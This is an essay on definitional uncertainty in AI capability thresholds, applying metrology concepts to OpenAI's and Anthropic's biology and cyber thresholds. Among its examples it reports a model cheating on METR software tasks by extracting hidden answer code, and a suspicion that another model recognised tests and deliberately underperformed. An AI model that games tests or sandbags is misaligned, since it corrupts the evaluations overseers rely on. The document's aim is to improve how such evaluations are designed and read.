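# Definitional uncertainty in vaguely worded AI capability thresholds

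## Capability thresholds and how developers judge whether one is crossed

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. AI companies began to publish thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was among the first. When it revised its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company remained substantially unsure whether they had passed it.

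Anthropic used biology as an example. Claude models now know enough biology to pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly and easily, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, as it could when models failed them. But passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either, since a model may answer questions about laboratory work and still be of little use to a beginner in the lab. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It looked for better evidence, including a large trial in a real laboratory, but those results were ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models come out before such a study is finished.

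Anthropic managed the doubt internally by putting the stricter safeguards in place as a precaution. The doubt mattered more outside the company, because a developer that cannot say whether its own model has crossed a threshold is poorly placed to persuade governments and competitors to respond.

### What a threshold is for

Anthropic based its first policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI adopted a broadly similar scheme within months.

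The current version of that scheme, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if its capabilities "significantly increase" existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it poses a "meaningful risk" of a qualitatively new route to such harm. OpenAI must then apply safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model, and is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

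Anthropic also wanted to use its thresholds to influence other companies and governments. When it reached an important one, it would install safeguards itself and then use its evidence to press others to follow. This happened only to a small extent, and Anthropic blames the ambiguity of the levels, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards too demanding for one company to build alone. However, California, New York and the European Union have taken up part of the idea. They have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which gives some legal weight to thresholds that companies wrote for themselves.

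Developers set capability thresholds years before they build the models the thresholds will apply to, because a risk that is absent today may arrive within a few model generations and safeguards take time to build. OpenAI put its High level for self-improvement at the point where AI may be beginning to accelerate research, so that its safety and security work would be well advanced before models approached the Critical level. Another advantage of setting thresholds early is that no one yet has a finished product to sell.

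Developers have to word thresholds to fit systems that nobody has seen. Large language models were essentially chat interfaces when Anthropic wrote its first policy, but by 2026 they browsed the web, ran code and operated computers. Anthropic had foreseen some of this difficulty and deliberately left its higher levels largely undefined. OpenAI defined its highest level, Critical, but added in April 2025 that it had no model at that level and expected to update its framework before any model reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said that the company "will" update the framework.

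### One determination, step by step

Accounts differ on how firm that plan was. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) both reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI's own post promised only to "evolve" the framework, and version 2, dated 15 April 2025, had already redrawn the risk areas and dropped the "low" and "medium" levels. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had already dissolved the team behind the framework in July.

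OpenAI continued to use the framework. On 17 November 2026 it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, the safety documentation for its newest models. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the card's verdicts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI still reached them "under our Preparedness Framework" and still expressed them as High and Critical in the same three areas. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a safety post OpenAI published the next day, arranges the company's protections by stage, from isolated test environments during research to close monitoring of internal use and defences against misuse after release. The procedure described below is from version 2 of the framework.

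OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could contribute to severe harm, and derives the wording of the threshold from it. Testers then take a variant of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, run it at its most capable settings and give it the best supporting software available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of the same model.

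The prepared model then goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. These measure proxies, which are easier to test than the capability itself and should go along with it. In biology, the tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Reaching that score does not establish that the model has crossed the capability threshold, which describes what people could do in the world with the model's help.

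OpenAI staff compile the scores, and anything that affects their interpretation, in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it may find that the model has not crossed it and recommend nothing further. The panel can also ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which might involve specialists probing the model by hand, a study in a wet laboratory or an assessment by an outside organisation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

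No test score decides by itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. The determination also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the only example OpenAI gives of such evidence is information about how sound the tests were. Low scores give the panel a ready reason to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed, while high scores only require it to deliberate. This asymmetry is probably deliberate. A model in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity passes nearly all the quick, easy tests, so automated testing adds little and the decision depends on the panel's judgment.

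There is a good case for leaving room for judgment, because a fixed pass mark would tie the company to tests that may prove faulty or too easy for the next model. But outsiders cannot check the panel's verdict without knowing what the panel took the threshold to mean. OpenAI also states that it wants evaluations with high precision and high recall, meaning few false alarms and few misses. Counting either kind of error presupposes a correct answer about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

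The published verdicts are less uniform than the procedure suggests. OpenAI "decided to treat" GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry. A year later, it was "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High in those areas and in cybersecurity, but stated flatly that none of them reached High in self-improvement. Treating a model as High means applying the safeguards, which a company can do without claiming to know that the model has reached that level.

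OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra in under four weeks. In early August it announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the model as the first to meet that level. New evidence probably explains most of the change, but OpenAI's description of the threshold also changed. In the framework, a model is at Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. The September post described the level as the ability to do this across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person's help once a day would fit the September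 phrase but arguably fail the framework's first test. Neither text specifies how many systems count as "many".

The biology results for GPT-6.2 raise a different sort of doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's own tests of Critical biological capability showed little progress over the previous Astra model. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains in some places and losses in others. Mowshowitz doubted that the models were at Critical but was not confident of it, and he suspected that Astra had noticed the tests and held back. If he is right, OpenAI lacks a test that the model cannot recognise. OpenAI was also developing four detailed scenarios to prepare for a model crossing the Critical threshold. The scenarios are meant to inform its safeguards and threat modelling, and some of that work must concern what would count as crossing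 the threshold.

### A parcel at the counter

Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for telling these situations apart. Suppose a courier refuses any parcel whose contents weigh more than 20 kilograms. The weight of the contents is the measurand, the quantity the courier intends to measure. Twenty kilograms is the limit, the value of the measurand at which the decision changes.

Researchers who study AI and weapons try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than without it. They give a task to one group that has the model and another that doesn't, then compare the results. The difference might be in success rates, hours or an expert's marks, and a figure for uplift means little unless the researchers say which. Uplift also depends on the baseline, which is the tools and help available to the comparison group. The better equipped that group is, the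 smaller the uplift. OpenAI sets the baseline for its High level in biology at the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The same model would show much less uplift if the comparison group had last year's chatbot.

The courier's scale is old, and repeated weighings of the same box vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 kilograms. The clerk weighs each box nine times and calculates from the averages that the contents weigh 20.1 kilograms. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of weighings, so each box's average has an uncertainty of 0.3/√9 = 0.1 kilograms, and the difference between the two averages has an uncertainty of about 0.14 kilograms. With the usual margin of twice that figure, the contents weigh between 19.8 and 20.4 kilograms. This is statistical uncertainty, which comes from a limited number of observations and shrinks as the clerk makes more of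 them.

Since the limit falls inside that range, she needs a decision rule, fixed in advance, that turns a measured result and its uncertainty into a verdict. A lenient courier refuses a parcel only if the whole range lies above 20 kilograms, and so accepts this one. A strict courier accepts a parcel only if the whole range lies below 20 kilograms, and so refuses it. Anthropic behaved like the strict courier when it applied safeguards to models without being sure they had crossed a threshold. The two couriers will agree once the range is narrow enough to exclude the limit. If the clerk weighs each box a hundred times and the average stays the same, the range narrows to just above the limit and both couriers refuse the parcel.

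Then the sender mentions that the box contains 0.4 kilograms of padding. The clerk's empty box had none, so she has been counting the padding as contents, which gives 20.1 kilograms. If the padding is packaging instead, the contents weigh 19.7 kilograms, and after a hundred weighings both couriers accept the parcel with equal confidence. A better scale won't tell her which weight to use. Somebody has to decide whether "contents" includes padding before she can say whether the parcel is acceptable.

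Anthropic attributes its difficulty mainly to measurement, since the science of evaluating models is not yet developed enough to give "dispositive answers". Better measurement would require larger and faster trials, and tests that models cannot recognize as tests. But the company also described the capability levels themselves as ambiguous, and larger trials cannot fix that. A developer that confuses the two problems may fund years of laboratory studies when it needed to rewrite a sentence, and still be unable to tell whether the threshold has been crossed.

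## Definitional uncertainty in the science of measurement

The courier had to decide whether "contents" included the padding before accepting or refusing the parcel. Metrologists call this kind of doubt definitional uncertainty. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* gives the standard definition. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology publishes it on behalf of eight international organisations so that laboratories use the same terms. Entry 2.27 of the third edition (2008) defines definitional uncertainty as the part of a measurement's uncertainty that arises because the definition of the measurand contains only a "finite amount of detail".

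A complete definition of a quantity would in principle take an infinite amount of information, as Phillips, Estler and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept*. In practice, Kacker explains in *True value and uncertainty in measurement*, people specify only the conditions that significantly affect the quantity, so the description of an ordinary measurand is necessarily incomplete. Every measurement therefore has some definitional uncertainty, and what matters in practice is whether it is small compared with the accuracy someone needs. A carpenter can ask for the width of a plank without mentioning the temperature, but the American standards institute NIST certifies the length of a gauge block only at exactly 20 °C.

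According to the first of JCGM's three notes to the entry, definitional uncertainty is the practical minimum uncertainty achievable in any measurement of the measurand. This limit applies even to instruments that nobody has built yet. According to the second note, any change in the descriptive detail produces a different definitional uncertainty. Two differently worded descriptions of one threshold may therefore have different definitional uncertainties, even if one was meant only to paraphrase the other. OpenAI's two descriptions of its Critical level in cybersecurity may be an example.

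The third note gives an older name, "intrinsic uncertainty", from clause D.3.4 of the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the companion document on how laboratories calculate uncertainty. The clause uses the example of measuring the thickness of a sheet of material at a stated temperature. A technician measures the sheet at one spot with a micrometer, then corrects for the instrument's calibration, the slight squeeze of its jaws and any difference between the sheet's temperature and the stated one to get the best estimate of the thickness. Measuring at another spot would have given a different thickness that fit the definition equally well, because the definition didn't specify where to measure. Reducing this uncertainty requires a more complete definition of the measurand.

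"Intrinsic" was a slightly misleading word, since it suggests that the doubt lies in the sheet, when it comes from what the customer left out of the order. The newer name is likely to become "definitional measurement uncertainty", which is how the concept appears in ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition that went to a vote between April and July and moves the concept to entry 3.2. JCGM has also proposed a new definition of measurement uncertainty in general. The third edition defines it as a parameter that describes the spread of values people attribute to a measurand, while the proposal defines it as "doubt about the value of the measurand". The singular "value" touches on a dispute over whether an incompletely defined quantity has one true value.

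### A shaft that is not quite round

Suppose a workshop makes a steel shaft from a drawing that specifies only "diameter 10 mm". The finished shaft is slightly out of round, so its diameter ranges from 9.996 mm to 10.004 mm depending on the direction. The workshop's gauge has a standard uncertainty of 0.001 mm, which is the uncertainty of a single reading expressed as a standard deviation. One inspector measures across the narrowest direction and gets about 9.996 mm, and another gives the shaft a quarter turn and gets about 10.004 mm. Neither has made a mistake, because the drawing doesn't specify a direction.

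The simplest way to put a figure on this is to treat every value in the range as equally likely, which statisticians call a rectangular distribution. If the range extends a distance *a* on either side of its middle, the variance is *a*²/3 and the standard deviation is *a*/√3. Here *a* is 0.004 mm, so the definitional component is 0.004/√3, or about 0.0023 mm. Independent components combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, a rule that Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, sets out. For the shaft, this gives:

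√(0.001² + 0.0023²) ≈ 0.0025 mm

If the workshop bought a perfect gauge, the first term would disappear, but the uncertainty would fall only from 0.0025 to 0.0023 mm, or about 8 per cent. The reduction is small because the components are squared before they are added, which gives the larger one more weight. The missing direction accounts for about 84 per cent of the combined variance.

The rectangular distribution is an assumption, and the result depends on it somewhat. If the shaft is a plain oval, its diameter changes slowly near the widest and narrowest directions and quickly in between, so a direction picked at random is more likely to give a value near one of the extremes. The divisor is then √2 instead of √3, which makes the definitional component about 0.0028 mm and the combined uncertainty 0.0030 mm. This combined uncertainty is about a fifth larger than under the rectangular assumption,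 and a better gauge would reduce it even less.

Changing the drawing to "mean diameter at 20 °C" removes most of the uncertainty. The mean is a single value even though the shaft's diameter varies with direction. If the shaft is a plain oval, two measurements at right angles will average to that mean whichever direction the inspector starts from. A little uncertainty remains because the shaft may taper, and the new wording doesn't specify where along its length to measure.

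Fixing the temperature matters less here, since a steel shaft of this size grows by only about 0.0001 mm per degree, but it illustrates a choice in how to define a measurand. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) describes two strategies for a metal rod whose length changes with temperature. One can leave temperature out of the definition and accept a larger intrinsic uncertainty, or define the measurand as "length at 20 °C", which allows a smaller uncertainty but requires the laboratory to measure the temperature and correct for any difference from 20 °C. Temperature then becomes a second measurand, and its definition is also incomplete.

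A more precise definition can also be the wrong one for its purpose. Mari considers a piston that has to pass through a cylinder. If an engineer defines the piston's diameter as its largest width and the cylinder's as its smallest, comparing the two numbers shows whether the piston will go through. Comparing mean diameters would not. The shaft in the example has a mean diameter of 10.000 mm and would appear to fit a round hole of 10.002 mm, but it would jam at its widest point. The workshop could make this mistake even if it measured the mean almost perfectly. A definition of "significant" help to a weapon-maker could fail in the same way if its writer chose it for ease of measurement and neglected the harm it was supposed to track.

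### Estimating its size

The usual method for physical objects is to keep the instrument and procedure the same and vary whatever the definition leaves open. The technician measures the sheet at many spots, or the inspector measures the shaft in many directions, and the standard deviation of the results estimates the definitional component. Piano calls this a Type A evaluation, which is based on the statistics of repeated measurements. The rectangular calculation above was a Type B evaluation, which uses other information, in this case a known range and an assumption about how the values are distributed across it.

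An analyst can follow the same steps for a sentence in a company policy by varying the interpretation instead of the direction of measurement. She first lists the readings, which are the precise interpretations of the wording that a competent reader could defend. She then calculates the result under each reading from the same data. Finally, she reports the spread of results and the statistical uncertainty for each reading.

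Medical laboratories have a good way of finding the possible readings of a vague definition. *Estimation of the measurement uncertainty and practical suggestion for the description* lists what the specification of a measurand must include: the biological system (such as blood, plasma or urine), the component (such as glucose), the kind of property (such as mass concentration) and the unit. Some quantities also need a method or a condition, such as the temperature for an enzyme. Each omitted item produces a set of readings. An order for "glucose" that doesn't mention the biological system has at least two readings, blood glucose and plasma glucose. According to the article, the uncertainty from a poorly specified measurand can be hard to estimate.

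A test of an AI model in June 2026 came close to following the three steps. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

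| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range where the tasks give reliable results |

Under the standard method, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end. Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplies the estimate by at least 24. METR could narrow the interval with more tasks and more runs, but more runs cannot settle whether a model that finds the answer key has "completed" the task.

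A model that copied the answer has not shown that it can do the work, which favours counting the attempt as a failure. A reader worried about dangerous capabilities might instead count it as a success, because breaking into the test environment is itself a formidable skill. There is also a case for excluding the attempt, since the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. METR's rule settles the question for its own measurand, but the ambiguity returns when someone uses the figure to judge whether a model has reached a threshold whose wording does not mention cheating.

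Not all of the spread in the table is definitional. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, so the very wide interval in the middle row is largely statistical. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

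Compressing the spread into a single number, as with the shaft, requires a weight for each reading. The total variance is then the average statistical variance within the readings plus the variance between their results. Only the first part shrinks as observations accumulate.

The courier's parcel shows how this can mislead. Its contents weighed 20.1 kilograms if padding counted and 19.7 if it didn't, each with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.14 kilograms. With equal weights, the average is 19.9 kilograms and the combined uncertainty is √(0.14² + 0.2²), or about 0.24 kilograms. After a hundred weighings of each box, the combined uncertainty is still 0.20 kilograms. But no interpretation of "contents" gives 19.9 kilograms, whereas the shaft does have a diameter of 10.001 mm in some direction. Nobody has a principled way to assign 50 per cent to one meaning of a word, either. When there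 are only a few distinct interpretations, it is more honest to report the result for each.

Statisticians do something similar in a multiverse analysis. After collecting its data, a research team still has to decide which participants to exclude, how to code their answers and which statistical model to fit. If there are two defensible options for the first decision, three for the second and four for the third, there are 24 possible analyses. The team runs all 24 and publishes every result, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice between defensible options.

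The two methods partly overlap. Discarding a participant who fell asleep is a decision about handling data and does not change the measurand, but redefining "success" from finishing a laboratory procedure to finishing it within a week does. Only choices that change the measurand contribute to definitional uncertainty, so an analyst estimating it has to separate them from choices about data handling.

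Both methods also depend on which interpretations the analyst lists. An analyst can shrink the spread by leaving out an awkward one, or inflate it by including one that no sensible person would defend. Writing the list before anyone sees the results gives some protection against this, especially if the writer has no stake in the verdict. The estimate still isn't objective, but critics can see the list and point out any interpretation that is missing.

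### Laboratories that measure different things under one name

Careful laboratories often discover definitional uncertainty by accident, when they get different answers. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bore, a machined hole, that is not perfectly round. A micrometer measures the distance between two opposite points. A coordinate measuring machine records many points around the edge and fits the best circle to them. A plug gauge finds the largest cylinder that will go in. All three results are called the "diameter", but they are different quantities, so improving the instruments will never make them converge. Engineers call this methods divergence, and Phillips and colleagues trace it to the incomplete definition of the diameter.

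A definition can be complete enough for one measurement method and inadequate for another. For example, the length of a metal part may be well specified for a probe that touches the surface, including a correction for how far the tip sinks in, but much less well specified for an optical instrument. An AI capability threshold developed with a written test in mind could have the same problem when applied to a laboratory trial.

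Analytical chemists coined the term "dark uncertainty" for variation between laboratories' results that their own uncertainty estimates don't account for. *Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to measurements of the width of the tiny lines on computer chips. It reanalyses a comparison in which three methods measured lines about 13 nanometres wide. A transmission electron microscope gave 12.9 ± 0.3 nm, a scanning electron microscope 13.4 ± 0.2 nm and an X-ray scattering method 12.6 ± 0.3 nm, all with 95 per cent intervals. The intervals for the scanning microscope and the X-ray method don't overlap.

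A statistician can combine these results in two ways. The common mean model treats all three as unbiased measurements of one quantity. With standard weighting, it gives an uncertainty of about ±0.15 nm, which would meet an industry roadmap's target of ±0.17 nm. The random effects model allows for the possibility that each method is off by some unknown amount. Dixson and colleagues used it to estimate a width of 13.0 nm with an uncertainty of ±0.8 nm, about five times that of the common mean model. They estimated the dark uncertainty at 0.5 nm, but with only three results, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 nm.

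An incomplete definition is one possible cause of the 0.5 nm disagreement. In cross-section the lines are closer to trapezoids than rectangles, so "width" could refer to the top, the bottom or some average. The X-ray method also averages over a much larger area than the microscopes do. But each method relies on its own physical model of how electrons or X-rays interact with the line, and any of those models may be wrong. The measurements also involved different people and tools. Because the comparison doesn't separate these possible causes, nobody can attribute the 0.5 nm to the definition alone.

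*Challenges in the size analysis of a silica nanoparticle mixture* reports that, during the certification of a silica nanoparticle reference material, some laboratories submitted data that did not represent the property the organisers had asked for, even though the request was clear. Some also reported unrealistically small or large uncertainties. The organisers could reject the data that did not fit the request because they had defined the property. Without a definition, they would have had only a set of differing sizes.

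The disagreement between GPT-6.2's two outside biology evaluators looks similar. They may have used "biological capability" to mean different abilities, or one of them may have had a poor test. National measurement institutes try to rule out the first explanation before a comparison begins, by agreeing on a definition of the measurand and then accounting for every difference between it and what each laboratory measures. If AI evaluators did the same and their results then agreed, the definition probably caused the original disagreement.

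Laboratories' results can agree and still be wrong, because comparing them doesn't reveal an error they all share. Dixson and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound. Similarly, if every AI evaluator used the same benchmark and interpreted it in the same way, their results might match closely even though the threshold could still be read in several other ways.

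### Random error, systematic error and construct validity

Definitional uncertainty is easy to confuse with other measurement faults, which have different remedies. Random error makes repeated results scatter unpredictably, and averaging reduces it. METR's tests have a good deal of random error at the top of the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. With so few, one extra success or failure can shift the estimate considerably. Writing more long tasks would reduce this error.

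Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. Piano's examples include a badly calibrated instrument, which a laboratory can correct after comparing it with a reliable standard. In METR's test, undetected cheating would cause systematic error, because METR counts cheating as failure only when it notices it. Any cheating it misses counts as success and raises the estimate. Better detection would reduce this error, but it wouldn't settle whether cheating should count as failure, which is the definitional part of the problem.

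Systematic error can occur even when the definition is clear. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) explains how metrologists separate the definition of a measurand, a piece of language, from its realisation, the physical system that approximately satisfies it. The official definition of the second assumes ideal conditions that no clock can fully meet. Metrologists know exactly what the clock should be doing, so they can estimate how far it falls short. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly creates a shortfall of this kind, but it is much harder for evaluators to estimate.

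Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) applies the term to the accurate measurement of abstract concepts such as deception or power-seeking. Anthropic's quick biology tests have a construct validity problem if the threshold concerns practical help to a beginner in a laboratory. A written quiz would be the wrong test of that help even if a developer had defined it precisely. Conversely, a realistic laboratory trial may measure practical help very well and still leave it unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, because nobody has decided how much help is "meaningful".

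The distinction requires a definition, because a test can only be said to measure the wrong thing if someone has specified the right one. In AI, such definitions are often missing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the concept being measured or none. For slightly less than half, the developers had published no argument or evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. *Position* (2025), which calls for AI evaluations to start from a theory of capability, attributes many of their failures to treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means.

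People also mistake definitional uncertainty for random error and try to average it away. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) examines a set of 353 word pairs widely used to test whether AI systems can judge how similar two words are. The set's creators asked people to rate each pair from 0 to 10. They knew the task was subjective but expected 13 to 16 raters per pair, a large number at the time, to average out the subjectivity.

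Averaging many raters' scores would work if they shared one idea of similarity and applied it a little inconsistently, but their ideas can differ. A rater who thinks similar words are ones that often occur together will give "money" and "laundering" a high score, while a rater who thinks they are words for similar things will give the pair a low one. A thousand raters would produce a very stable average, but its value would depend on how many of them held each view. Similarly, if hundreds of inspectors each measure the shaft in a random direction, their average will settle precisely on the mean diameter, and the workshop will have adopted that definition without anyone checking that it is the one the customer needs.

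## What "meaningful uplift to novices" leaves undefined

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety policy threshold for models that could help people with modest training make a biological or chemical weapon. A model could cross either threshold without crossing the other. Someone comparing the policies might reasonably miss this, because both thresholds are easy to summarize as "meaningful uplift to novices", a phrase that appears in neither text.

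In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that help counts only if the person could not have got it without the model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for "non-novel" weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to acquire and use such weapons.

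| | OpenAI, High level (April 2025) | Anthropic, non-novel weapons (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science or engineering degrees |
| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None stated |
| How much help | "Meaningful", and enough to enable the outcome | "Significantly" |
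| Outcome | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Creating or obtaining a weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and deploying it |

Anthropic revised its separate threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists that change and a change to the threshold for AI research, but no change to the threshold in the table.

Suppose a model can help a physics graduate buy an existing agent and release it with catastrophic results, but can't help make one. Anthropic's wording covers that model because it includes obtaining a weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating a threat. Another model might guide a biology graduate through making a small amount of a known toxin, too little to cause a catastrophe. That model may reach OpenAI's High level, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's threshold.

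OpenAI says its thresholds "concretely describe" what a model might help someone do. An evaluator designing a trial from either company's text would still have to decide who takes part, what the comparison group may use, what the task is, how to measure improvement, how long people may try and how much improvement is enough. If each of these six choices had only two options, there would be 64 versions of the threshold, although some of the combinations make little sense.

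### Who counts as a novice

OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic, relevant technical background, which is more knowledge than the everyday word suggests. When the company warned in June 2025 that its next models might reach the High level, Fortune (2025) described the people of most concern as having "little to no scientific expertise", but such people fall outside OpenAI's definition.

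If "relevant" is read strictly, a novice is a biology or chemistry student with some laboratory experience. If it is read loosely, a software engineer would qualify. Anthropic omits the word, and its example of an undergraduate degree would cover a mathematician with no laboratory experience. Which kind of novice shows more uplift depends on the difficulty of the task. Biology students would probably show more than mathematicians on a hard task, because they can act on advice that a mathematician would botch, and less on an easy one, because many of them would succeed without the model.

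The threshold also leaves unclear how many novices the model has to enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, points out that the High level could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. The threshold could reasonably refer to the typical novice, whose chances a trial can estimate from an average. It could also reasonably refer to the most able few, since an attack needs only one group to succeed. Among a million people with suitable training, 0.01 per cent is a hundred people. A model would cross the threshold much earlier on this second reading, but that would be hard to show in a trial. If evaluators recruited 200 novices at random, there would be a 98 per cent chance that none of them belonged to the most able 0.01 per cent.

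Anthropic's wording includes groups, which OpenAI's does not mention. A team of three can divide the work and fill some of the gaps in one another's knowledge, so it would do better than one person even without a model. If the model mainly supplies missing knowledge, teams would probably show less uplift than individuals, but if the work is too much for one person, only teams might get far enough to benefit from the model.

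### What the comparison group may use

OpenAI's baseline is "unlimited access" to the tools available in 2021. "Tools" could mean a search engine and the published literature. It could also include anything a determined person could have paid for that year, such as specialised software or the services of a commercial laboratory, and the word "unlimited" gives this broader reading some support. Uplift would be smaller under the broader reading.

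OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, makes the baseline less clear. Its description of the second of three risk tiers repeats the High wording almost word for word, including the 2021 baseline. But the example for that tier is information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the "open internet" or in manuals, with no date given. An internet search now often returns an answer written by an AI model, so the description and the example no longer imply the same comparison group.

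Anthropic's wording gives no baseline, so one evaluator might compare the model with no AI at all, and another with the AI models already on the market. Uplift would be larger in the first comparison. The policy sets a baseline, the best AI models of 2023, only in a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic may have current tools in mind, because it recommends that developers show that users "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm through the developers' products, which suggests a comparison with what those users can already do.

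Comparing a model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, shows how much AI as a whole has added to a novice's abilities, up to and including that model. Comparing it with a moving baseline of current tools shows only how much that one release would add.

As models improve, uplift measured against a fixed baseline increasingly differs from uplift measured against the previous model. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices complete some task with the tools of 2021, and that four successive models raise the figure to 8, 12, 18 and 26 per cent. If "meaningful" meant doubling the success rate or adding 10 percentage points, none of the four would cross the threshold when compared with its predecessor, because no model improves on the one before by more than 1.6 times or 8 points. Compared with the 2021 tools, the second model more than doubles the success rate, the third adds 13 points,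 and the fourth makes novices about five times as likely to succeed.

This accumulation of small steps is the main argument for a fixed baseline. With a moving baseline, each release would also raise the baseline for the developer's next model, making that model look safer. A fixed baseline also keeps results from different years comparable, which helps a regulator tell whether the danger is growing.

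The argument for a moving baseline is that it measures what a developer's decision to release a model would change. If a would-be attacker can already download a free model that gives the same help, withholding a new one prevents very little. A fixed 2021 baseline would still count all of that help as uplift from the new model. Eventually every competent model would exceed the threshold, which would then no longer distinguish releases that change nothing from those that change a great deal.

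Both baselines are hard to apply. Web pages and search engines have changed since 2021, and each year it gets harder to recruit students who learned their biology without a chatbot. People who learned with one may do better than the students of 2021 even when they work alone, which would make a trial understate the uplift. An evaluator who prefers a moving baseline has to decide which current tools to include. A chatbot that refuses to discuss weapons helps the comparison group much less than the same chatbot with its safeguards bypassed.

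OpenAI makes both comparisons, at different stages. It measures the High level against 2021, which it elsewhere gives as an example of a time before frontier AI could have contributed to the harm. For safeguards, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes a "marginal risk" clause that would let OpenAI reduce its protections if other developers had already released systems so dangerous that doing so added no risk. OpenAI would have to remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. The critique welcomes the clause but expresses doubt that OpenAI will keep to it. The division is sensible in principle, because the fixed comparison helps establish whether a model is dangerous and the moving one helps establish how much good restricting it would do.

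### What people have to achieve

To "create" a known threat could mean producing a dangerous agent in any amount, or producing a finished weapon. A finished weapon is harder to produce, so fewer people would succeed with or without the model. That usually narrows the percentage-point gap between the two success rates, but their ratio may go up or down.

Anthropic's threshold extends to deployment, but it is unclear how much of the work the model has to help with. A strict reading requires significant help with the whole sequence, from acquiring the weapon to using it. On a broader reading, help with a single stage is enough if novices can already manage all the others, because that help makes the whole project possible. A model would cross the threshold earlier on the broader reading.

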